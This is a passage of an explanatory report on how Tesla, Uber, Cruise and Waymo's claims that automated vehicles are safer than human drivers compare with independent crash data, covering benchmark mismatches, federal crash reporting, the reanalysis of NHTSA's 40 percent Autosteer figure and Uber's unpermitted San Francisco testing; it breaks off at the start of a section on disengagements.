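# How developers' safety claims about autonomous vehicles held up against independent crash data

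## How a claim to be safer than human drivers is made and tested

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by computer for some or all of a journey. Since about 2016, four American developers of such vehicles have said that their cars are safer than human drivers or soon would be. Tesla sells driver-assistance software to car owners. Uber, the ride-hailing company, ran a fleet of test cars in the late 2010s. Cruise was the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

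In a comparative safety claim, a developer says that its system causes or suffers less harm than a named alternative, usually human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, gives the toll on US roads in 2013 as 32,719 deaths and 2.3 million reported injuries. Alcohol plays a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes, and computers don't drink, which is a good reason to expect automated cars to do better but doesn't show that they do. Kalra and Paddock also point out that the software may cope badly with foul weather or complicated streets, and that it makes new kinds of crash possible, such as one caused by a hacker. Finding out whether a car is safer therefore requires counting its crashes and comparing them with those of human drivers.

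### Driver assistance and driverless operation

SAE International, an engineers' association, grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, bases its rules on that scale. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines the levels roughly as follows. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both at once, but the human driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set conditions, and the people inside are passengers. A Level 5 car would do all the driving everywhere, but none exists yet.

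NHTSA classifies Levels 1 and 2 as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems, although the second name suggests a higher level. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

The crash rate of a Level 2 car measures how safely the human and the software drive together. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every hundred miles and the owner grabs the wheel in time every time, the crash record will be clean, but it won't show what would happen if the owner fell asleep. The human can also make the combination less safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. These effects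 can't be separated using a crash count alone. A company can fairly claim that its customers crash less with the system on if the data support it, but it needs different evidence to claim that the car could therefore drive without them.

The same caution applies to Level 4 cars during testing. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always put a trained operator behind the wheel and then try to work out what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. Waymo avoids this difficulty in its published comparison by using only "rider-only" miles, those with no human driver in the vehicle.

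### The comparison as four numbers

Waymo, on the page where it publishes its safety data, says that the exercise "boils down to 4 simple counts". They are the system's crashes, the miles the system drove, the crashes of the human drivers in the comparison, and the miles those humans drove. Miles are the usual measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. Dividing crashes by miles gives a rate for each side, and the human rate is the benchmark. Then:

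reduction = 1 − (system rate ÷ benchmark rate)

If a fleet has 20 crashes in 10 million miles, its rate is 2 per million miles. If human drivers have 4 per million miles, the fleet's rate is 50 percent lower (1 − 2/4).

Companies also express reductions in crash rates as multiples, saying that a car is so many times safer. Five times safer means an 80 percent reduction and ten times safer means 90 percent, so doubling the multiple removes only another tenth of the original crashes. Miles between crashes, the inverse of the crash rate, is even easier to misread. Waymo quotes an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of recommended practices for studies of this kind. One system travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has cut crashes per mile by 25 percent and the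 second by 50 percent.

The four numbers come from different sources. Counts of human drivers' crashes come mostly from police reports, and their mileage comes from state traffic estimates, so anyone can look those up. The regulator receives reports of at least some of the system's crashes. The company knows how many miles the system has driven, but outsiders know only if the company publishes the figure.

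### Ways the comparison goes wrong

The arithmetic is trivial, and almost every dispute about it is really a dispute over whether the two sides of the division match.

A comparison of crash rates can mislead if the two sides define a crash differently. In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, complained to NHTSA that Tesla had counted its own crashes only when an airbag went off but had compared them with federal figures for crashes that left a vehicle needing a tow. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they pointed out that the towing standard includes many milder crashes. A mismatch in that direction favors the system regardless of how safely it drives. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because operators of driverless cars have had to report bumps that an ordinary motorist would not, such as a car scraping its underside as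 it turns into a car park. IIHS reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and judged only 22 percent to be police-reportable, meaning serious enough that an ordinary driver would be expected to report them to the police. A critic who divides the raw total by mileage and compares the result with police data will therefore make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are.

Crash rates also depend on where the driving takes place. In the human benchmarks that Waymo uses, drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A system with a rate of 1.95 in Phoenix would match the average driver there, but comparing it with the San Francisco benchmark would show a 71 percent reduction. Waymo tries to account for these differences by using local data, leaving freeways out of the benchmark, and giving more weight to the parts of each city where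 its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the human mileage data are annual averages. With driver assistance, the owner decides when to switch the system on. If owners mostly use it on easy roads, its crash rate will be lower partly because of the roads.

The car's age also affects the comparison. The average vehicle on US roads is much older than the average Tesla, according to the senators' letter, and newer cars from many manufacturers have features that prevent crashes or make them less severe. A new car with driving software may therefore have a lower crash rate than the national average mainly because it is new. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. Waymo says it compares its cars with all human drivers in the area because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo,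 and old cars and drunk drivers belong in the benchmark for that purpose. To show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person in an equally modern car, a company would need a benchmark that excludes them. Mileage figures for such drivers hardly exist, so companies seldom test this harder claim with crash rates.

Many human drivers' crashes never enter the statistics because the drivers settle privately or keep quiet to protect their insurance premiums. NHTSA researchers estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. For crashes with only property damage, Waymo's page has two different figures, 60 percent and 69.7 percent, both attributed to the same NHTSA study. Correcting for unreported crashes makes a large difference. If police data show 4 human injury crashes per million miles and the system has 2, the reduction is 50 percent. But if police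 record only 68 percent of the human crashes, the true human rate is 4 ÷ 0.68, or 5.9, and the reduction is 66 percent. For property damage, the correction multiplies the human rate by 2.5 on the lower estimate and 3.3 on the higher, so results for milder crashes depend more on the estimate of how many go unreported. Waymo corrects for underreporting in injury crashes in general but not in airbag and serious-injury crashes. This probably makes Waymo look worse by comparison, since some of those human crashes must go unreported too.

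The last mistake, which even careful people make, is confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then run into each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. But each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, so the rate of crashed vehicles is 1 per 100 miles. A company's fleet data gives a crashed-vehicle rate, because its mileage leaves out the cars its vehicles collide with. Official summaries tend to give the crash rate. In 2022, according to figures on Waymo's page, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Anyone who compares a fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure will conclude that a system exactly as good as the average driver crashes nearly 80 percent more often. Because this mistake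 makes the developer's fleet look worse, it is more likely to appear in criticism of safety claims than in the claims themselves.

### Small counts and rare deaths

Even a well-matched comparison can rest on too few crashes. Statisticians usually model crash counts with a Poisson distribution, which suits rare, independent events. Under this model, a count typically differs from its long-run average by about the square root of the count. One hundred crashes are enough to estimate a fleet's crash rate to within about 20 percent either way, but if a fleet has had only four, its long-run average could plausibly be anything from about one to about ten.

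A company's millions of miles can support a valid comparison with the trillions that Americans drive, though people sometimes object that they are too few. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample, and adding miles to the larger one soon stops helping. Waymo shows this with a stage of its own record at which it had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human sample in the exercise passed 100 million miles, making it larger barely changed the error bars. A developer needs enough events in its own fleet, or a large enough difference from the benchmark.

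A fleet with no events needs separate treatment because its observed rate is zero at any mileage, but nobody believes its risk is zero. The rule of three says that if an event has not happened in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ for small p. This chance falls to 5 percent when pn is almost exactly 3. So a fleet that has driven 30 million miles without killing anyone has shown, at 95 percent confidence, only that its death rate is below 10 per 100 million miles, while the human rate in 2013 was 1.09.

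Doctors face the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The question of thoroughness also applies to cars, because a clean record may mean only that the manufacturer never heard about a crash.

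Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to fatalities. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars kill people no more often than human drivers do, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That figure is 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

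This demonstration requires the least driving because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive if some deaths occurred, first to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent, and then to show that the rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers. For the comparison with human drivers, they also required an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

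| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no events, to show a rate no higher than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20 percent improvement on it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

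Testing a claim about deaths takes about 70 times as many miles as testing a claim about injuries, because injuries are about 70 times as common. A larger improvement is easier to detect, but by the same formula, a system that halved the death rate would still need more than a billion miles of driving to prove the improvement. The human benchmark also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.12 in 2015, according to later testimony from RAND.

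Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. That conclusion still looks right for deaths. But their assumption of 100 test cars is out of date, because a company that opens a taxi service collects miles far faster. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by June 2026, which is more than every mileage in the injury column but less than every mileage in the column for deaths. Developers with good data therefore tend to argue from injuries and airbag deployments, and leave the reader to infer that deaths will follow the same pattern, as they may well do.

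### What companies must report

Most outside checks on these claims start from crash reports collected under the Standing General Order (SGO), which the federal regulator NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order requires named manufacturers and operators, 106 of them in May 2026, to report certain crashes. Before the order, NHTSA heard about such crashes late and inconsistently. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

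The maker of a Level 2 system must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. These are crashes in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or anyone else outside a car) was struck. The report is due within five days of the company receiving notice, which can be an unverified allegation in a lawsuit or a news story. Operators of automated driving systems must report all of these crashes and any in which a vehicle needed a tow. Once a month, they must also report lesser crashes if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000. They must report crashes below that sum only if their own car struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

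The 30-second window matters most for driver assistance. A system may steer into danger and the driver may take the wheel just before impact, and under a narrow window that crash would be attributed to the driver. Tesla uses five seconds in its own statistics. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) defends the longer window as an allowance for the handover between car and driver and for drivers who are unsure which of them is in control. The window identifies crashes to investigate and does not assign blame, and it will also include some that a driver caused alone, well after switching the system off.

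NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rules on June 16, 2025. The April 2023 version had required reports of Level 2 crashes that ended in a tow, even if nobody was hurt and no airbag deployed, and of every automated-driving crash, however slight the damage. NHTSA dropped both requirements on the grounds that minor crashes rarely gave it anything to act on. The new threshold brings the data closer to what human drivers report, but crash counts from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. If a company's reported crashes fell in the second half of 2025, the drop may reflect the looser rules rather than safer driving.

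A larger gap is the lack of mileage data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, states that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Without mileage, no one can calculate a crash rate, and raw totals are badly misleading. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving and 3,704 on driver assistance, even though millions of cars have Level 2 driver assistance and driverless fleets are small. This is partly because the reporting rules are stricter for automated driving, and partly because crashes are easier to detect. A robotaxi operator knows almost at once when one of its cars hits something, whereas the maker of a privately owned car may never hear of the crash unless the owner calls. Makers of driver assistance whose cars transmit more data will also tend to report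 more crashes, so ranking companies by raw totals would unfairly make them look worse. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of a crash as confidential business information, and without that account an outsider often cannot tell what happened.

Several commenters asked NHTSA to fill these gaps in 2026, and the agency declined. In its May notice, NHTSA described the SGO as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it was not currently designed to support comparison scorecards. The agency argued that adding fleet mileage would change the programme's focus and burdens, and that it can ask for mileage once it has opened an investigation. It also declined to require reports of near-misses because of the burden. It said that independently verifying reports would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh.

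The point about delay is reasonable, since a regulator looking for a faulty part wants quick, rough reports. The point about burden is weak for mileage, at least for robotaxi operators, who can hardly run a fleet without knowing how far it drives. It is stronger for older Level 2 cars that transmit little data. The lack of mileage data also limits independent research. When IIHS tried to calculate crash rates for driverless cars, it could do so only for Waymo, because no other company had published its driverless miles. The two senators said of the missing data that "NHTSA should close that gap, not accept it."

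NHTSA may yet do so. It plans to turn the SGO into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of what companies must disclose. The Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda lists a separate NHTSA project on how to assess the performance of automated driving. According to the entry, the agency intends to identify metrics that would predict safety outcomes and track them.

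## Tesla Autopilot: the 40 percent crash reduction and the quarterly mileage figures

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, partly as a software update to existing cars. The system combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which holds the car in its lane. For most of the next decade, Tesla supported its claim that Autopilot made driving safer with a federal finding that crashes had fallen by almost 40 percent and, from 2018, with its own quarterly figures for miles driven per accident.

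### The federal figure and how Tesla used it

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither the driver nor the automatic emergency braking had reacted, although NHTSA's reconstruction showed that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds.

NHTSA opened an inquiry that June and closed it on January 19, 2017. It found no defect but added that closing the case was not a finding that none existed. The closing report, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), has one short paragraph on crash rates. The agency used mileage and airbag data from Tesla for 43,781 cars to calculate airbag deployments per mile before and after each car received Autosteer. According to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*, the rates were 1.3 per million miles before and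 0.8 after. NHTSA wrote that the crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation".

According to a footnote, the rates cover all miles driven, whether or not Autopilot was on. An owner who never used Autosteer therefore counted toward the "after" rate just as much as one who used it daily.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted the 40 percent sentence the same day, and Fortune (2017) reported it as support for his view that Autopilot was preventing accidents and saving lives. Tesla later made a stronger claim, describing the drop in crash rates that NHTSA had reported after installation as an effect of Autopilot. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018) objected that Tesla kept saying the US government had found Autopilot "to reduce crash rates by as much as 40%".

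Tesla repeated the 40 percent claim in March 2018, after driver Walter Huang died in a crash with Autopilot on. This time NHTSA contradicted it, saying in a statement that May that it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency called its analysis a "cursory comparison" to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, since a higher rate might have justified further investigation. That is a sensible use for a rough calculation, but NHTSA had published the figure in 2017 without this explanation, so it shares the blame for how people read it.

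### The missing miles

Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis firm in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data on February 24, 2017. The agency promised an answer by mid-April but then stopped responding. The firm sued in June, and in July NHTSA refused the request on the grounds that disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court opinion went against the agency, the government released the spreadsheet on November 27, 2018, 641 days after the request. The firm published its reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in February 2019.

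To compare crash rates before and after an update, an analyst has to know each car's mileage when it received the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for this figure, but Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before Autosteer was installed and the next reading after it. If the two readings match, the installation mileage is known. If they are, for example, 10,000 and 16,000, the car drove an unknown share of those 6,000 miles without Autosteer and the rest with it. NHTSA left such miles out and often counted zero miles where a reading was blank, but it still counted the crashes.

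| What Tesla reported for the car | Cars | Airbag deployments before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag deployments after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching readings | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two different readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading (NHTSA assumed the car came with Autosteer) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
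| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The bottom row reproduces NHTSA's result, a 39 percent fall from 1.33 deployments per million miles before Autosteer to 0.81 after. But 18 of the 86 deployments before Autosteer come from groups of cars for which NHTSA counted no miles in that period. Leaving out only those 18 reduces the fall to 22 percent.

The cars with two different readings are a bigger problem because NHTSA left the distance between the readings unassigned. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that this distance was 2.6 times the distance NHTSA had counted as "before". The cars' crash rate rose by about 60 percent after installation if they covered all the unassigned distance without Autosteer, and fell by about 77 percent if they covered all of it with Autosteer. The unassigned miles were concentrated in cars with very few recorded miles before installation,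 so NHTSA's method probably inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate.

Only the 5,714 cars with matching readings have complete data. Their rate rose from 0.76 airbag deployments per million miles to 1.21, an increase of 59 percent.

This is enough to discredit the 40 percent figure, but it doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes. With only 32 airbag deployments before and 64 after, the Poisson model gives a 95 percent range for the increase of roughly 4 to 140 percent, and that range assumes every record is right, which may not be true. The firm also fitted a statistical model in which Autosteer more than doubled the odds of a deployment, but in the same model, driving farther made a deployment less likely. The firm acknowledged that this odd result might mean the data were too inaccurate to settle the question.

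NHTSA's list also had a selection bias. It contained only cars that eventually had Autopilot, so it left out any car wrecked before the update. This makes the "before" crash rate too low and exaggerates any increase. The firm mentions the problem, but finds it remarkable that 83 of the 86 cars with an airbag deployment before Autosteer stayed in service afterwards, which is what one would expect if the wrecked cars were missing from the list. Some of the early miles also predate other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, that could have lowered the crash rate on their own. This would make any increase look smaller. Teslas of the same age without Autopilot would have made a natural control group, but NHTSA never asked for their data.

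Tesla replied, in a statement to Autocar, that the reanalysis had dismissed all but 5,714 of the 43,781 cars and covered only about 0.5 percent of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. The first objection is weakened because those 5,714 cars account for 65 percent of the miles NHTSA counted before installation. The second is irrelevant because later driving cannot fill in a missing odometer reading from 2016. NHTSA said only that it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest".

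### Miles per accident

Tesla's statement also pointed to newer data, the quarterly figures on miles traveled per accident that it had begun publishing in October 2018. For the third quarter of 2018, Tesla reported one accident or "crash-like event" per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.92 million miles without it. It compared these figures with a national average of one crash per 492,000 miles.

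On these numbers, a Tesla on Autopilot went 6.8 times as far between accidents as the average American car. But a Tesla without Autopilot still went 3.9 times as far as the average car, so most of the apparent advantage must come from the cars, their owners, the roads they use, or the way Tesla and the government count crashes. Autopilot could account for at most the remaining factor of 1.7.

The reports continued in much the same form for seven years. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, against a national average of one per 702,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Autopilot now looked nine times as safe as the average, although InsideEVs noted that mileage per crash with Autopilot had fallen for a third consecutive quarter.

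The largest mismatch with the national average is in what counts as a crash. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) explains that Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. The national figure of one crash per 492,000 miles implies about 6.5 million crashes a year, close to the number that police record. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. If that share applies, the country had one airbag crash per 2.7 million miles, and Autopilot's 3.34 million is 1.2 times as far. This estimate is rough and somewhat unfair to Tesla, because the company's first report included some near misses, according to Fox Business' *Tesla Autopilot drives better than humans, company stats reveal*, and the national figure counts crashes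 rather than crashed vehicles.

By 2025 Tesla was using the national average based on tow-away crashes that Senators Markey and Blumenthal criticized. When a former NHTSA statistician redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Teslas and the national average, the advantage for Teslas using driver assistance fell from tenfold to about threefold.

Other differences also favored Autopilot:

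- **Roads.** Owners use Autopilot mainly on limited-access highways, which, as Electrek (2025) pointed out, are the safest roads. The national average includes city streets.
- **Cars.** The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, according to Reuters.
- **Drivers.** In a survey that Goodall used, 0.7 percent of Tesla owners were under 25, against 12 percent of licensed drivers.
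- **Moments of use.** Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla's five-second window leaves out any crash that comes later than that.

Tesla's best defense is that its case doesn't depend on the national average. On the page explaining its later Full Self-Driving figures, Tesla concedes that its estimate of that average has limitations that could skew it either way, and says the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison is with manually driven Teslas. The same argument works for Autopilot, because comparing Teslas with Teslas removes most of the differences in cars, owners and crash definitions. It doesn't remove the difference in roads.

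### Adjusting for roads and age

Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, tried to remove that difference too. His study covers the eleven quarters from July 2018 to March 2021 and compares Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas that people were driving themselves while active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, were on. By Tesla's figures, the cars on Autopilot had a 43 percent lower crash rate on average.

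Goodall used two studies to estimate where people used Autopilot and how much riskier ordinary roads are than freeways. In an MIT study of 28 instrumented vehicles, most of them Teslas, drivers covered 93 percent of their Autopilot miles but only 30 percent of their manual miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, which the study treats as freeways. In a federal study of about 3,500 drivers, people crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

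In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's Autopilot figure was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If 93 percent of those miles were on freeways, and the crash rate on other roads was 2.01 times as high, the rate was 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Drivers in the federal study covered 28 percent of their miles on freeways. With that mix of roads, the Autopilot rate would be 38.6 (0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9). The same adjustment raises the rate for manual driving only from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage that quarter therefore falls from 51 percent to 22 percent. Over all eleven quarters it falls from 43 percent to 10 percent, and in two of them the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

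Tesla owners are also concentrated in age groups that crash less. Adjusting for age raised the reported crash rates by about 11 percent. The adjustment applies equally to driving with and without Autopilot, so it matters only when comparing Tesla drivers with the general public. Goodall considered a direct comparison impossible because Tesla's threshold for counting a crash was unclear.

The 10 percent figure also deserves some skepticism. Goodall lists five assumptions behind it, including that driving habits from around Boston in early 2018 hold for the whole country and that the federal study's crashes resemble Tesla's. The second of these matters a great deal because the ratio of 2.01 comes from a broad class of crashes, many without airbag deployments. For airbag crashes alone, the rates in the same federal data are 29 per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 elsewhere. Using that ratio,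 the adjustment would not reduce Autopilot's advantage. But the airbag rates are based on only about nine crashes, too few to support any adjustment. Goodall's use of the broader class was reasonable, since Tesla described its threshold as covering nearly any crash above about 12 miles an hour. Road type probably explains much of the 43 percent, but the public data are not sufficient to measure its share.

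### The revised history

Comparing Teslas with Teslas also requires a stable figure for manual driving. Tesla originally published two figures, one for driving with active safety features and one for driving without them. It merged them starting with the second quarter of 2021, and in January 2023 it recalculated the earlier quarters to match. Tesla explained that it had found duplicate crashes, faulty mileage records and events in which no restraint had deployed.

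*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared archived copies of the page and found that the revision lowered Autopilot's crash rate by an average of 3.6 percent. The merged rate for manual driving is close to the old rate without active safety features, when it should be close to the old rate with them. Automatic emergency braking comes on by default every time a driver starts a Tesla, so nearly all manual miles should have at least one active safety feature running. In the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without, and the merged rate is 101.6. Taken at face value, these figures mean that active safety features were on for about 1 percent of manual miles.

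In eight of the eleven quarters, the merged rate is higher than both of the rates that went into it. An average can't exceed both, so Tesla must also have changed the underlying counts. Goodall considers several explanations, including unusual definitions and missing data, and concludes that outsiders can't choose between them without more information from Tesla. The revision raised Autopilot's advantage over manual driving in one quarter from 51 percent, using the original rate with active safety features, to 79 percent.

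### The 2021 investigation and the recall

While Tesla was publishing these averages, NHTSA was studying individual crashes. It opened a new investigation on August 13, 2021, because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting stationary emergency vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). The agency expanded it in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024.

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They set aside 489 for reasons such as too little data, another driver being at fault, or Autopilot being off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) describes three patterns in the other 467. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In 111, the driver nudged the wheel and switched off Autosteer, apparently without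 realizing it, and the car drifted out of its lane. Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for at least ten seconds in 19. Where they could reconstruct the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers had braked in the last second or not at all. These drivers had nevertheless passed Tesla's attention checks. In 2017, NHTSA had concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to deal with the risk of misuse. It now described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and called Tesla an outlier among makers of similar systems for combining permissive automation with weak checks on the driver.

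On December 12, 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled all its US models with Autopilot, about 2 million cars. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more effective warnings.

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation exposed a weakness in Tesla's crash statistics. Tesla learns of crashes mainly through its cars' cellular connection, and NHTSA found that it largely receives data only when an airbag or a similar device has deployed. Nationally, airbags deploy in 18 percent of police-reported crashes, which suggests that most milder crashes never reach Tesla's count, although nobody has measured what fraction of Tesla crashes the company detects. The investigation does not refute the claim that Tesla owners crash less with Autopilot on. NHTSA was looking for a defect and did not calculate a crash rate, and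 a system can prevent many ordinary crashes while causing some that an attentive driver would have avoided.

Restricting the comparison to airbag crashes would not fully solve this, because Tesla misses some of those too. A car may have no signal, or the crash may destroy its antenna. Investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had not reported, and Quality Control Systems Corp. had warned in 2019 that severe crashes on remote roads would be the hardest to detect. If Autopilot crashes happen disproportionately on such roads, the missing data make Autopilot look safer than it is, even in a comparison with other Teslas. NHTSA has also questioned how promptly Tesla reports the crashes it does know about. In October 2025, it opened an audit of Tesla crash reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

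NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall had worked. Reuters reported that the second investigation was still active in May 2026, nearly two and a half years after the recall.

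## Uber: the test programme and the death in Tempe

Uber tested automated cars on public roads from 2016 and described safety mainly as a future benefit of the technology. Unlike Tesla, which published figures that outsiders could recalculate, Uber does not appear to have published a crash rate before March 18, 2018, when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was trying to build a Level 4 system, but its test cars relied on a paid operator in the driver's seat to take over when the software failed. The fullest account of the programme is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but has no power to regulate.

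### Uber's public statements

In May 2016, Uber's *Steel City's New Wheels* (2016) announced tests in Pittsburgh and said that car accidents killed 1.3 million people a year and that human error played a part in 94 percent of the accidents. The company expected self-driving cars to mean far fewer deaths "in the future". That August, in another Uber post (2016), Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, gave the figure for human error as 90 percent and called road deaths a tragedy that the technology could help solve.

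Neither the human-error figure nor the share of deaths involving alcohol is evidence about Uber's own software. Uber was unusually well placed to make a proper comparison, because its ride-hailing business covered 1.2 billion miles a month, according to Kalanick's post. The company could have built a human benchmark from its own drivers and compared its test cars' crashes and mileage with it.

When Uber began carrying passengers in its self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, officials said there had been no accidents there so far, according to AFP's *Uber launches groundbreaking driverless car service* (2016). The Verge reported that the company also promised to be open about any accidents, however minor. Uber acknowledged that the cars needed a safety driver because "they require human intervention in many conditions, including bad weather", according to MarketWatch's *Uber Deploys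 Self-driving Car Fleet In Pittsburgh* (2016).

### San Francisco without a permit

Uber extended the service to San Francisco on December 14, 2016, without the testing permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required. Twenty companies already had one, according to the DMV statement in SiliconANGLE (2016). The permit cost $150 and required proof of insurance.

In its launch post, Uber argued that the rules covered only cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them, and that its own cars were "not yet ready" to do that. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the self-driving unit, compared the cars to Teslas on Autopilot, which needed no permit. He said Uber's cars were "no different than any other car on the road today" because trained operators were watching them (*Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*).

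The wording of the law gave Levandowski some support, since it defined an autonomous vehicle by its ability to drive without human monitoring. But as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Runs a Red Light for Autonomous Vehicle Policy* pointed out, permit holders had to keep a human in the driver's seat, ready to take over. If having such a driver exempted a car, almost nobody would have needed a permit. A permit would also have required Uber to report its crashes to the state.

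Just after the launch, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of the cars running a red light. Uber suspended the operator and said that the incident "was due to human error" (Worland, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco*). It added that such incidents were why it believed in building self-driving cars. Two months later, The New York Times, citing two employees and internal documents, reported that the mapping software had failed to recognize six traffic lights, according to The Verge's *A self-driving Uber ran a red light last December*. Both accounts can be true, because the operator should have stopped the car. But Uber had used the incident to argue for replacing human drivers, even though its software had apparently failed first.

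The DMV revoked the cars' registrations on December 21, and Uber took them to Arizona, one of the states its launch post had praised for avoiding complex rules. The Detroit Bureau reported that the company later obtained the California permit and resumed testing in that state.

### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when the operator takes over from the software or the software hands back control. California required permit holders to report how often this happened, and people used the figures to rank developers.

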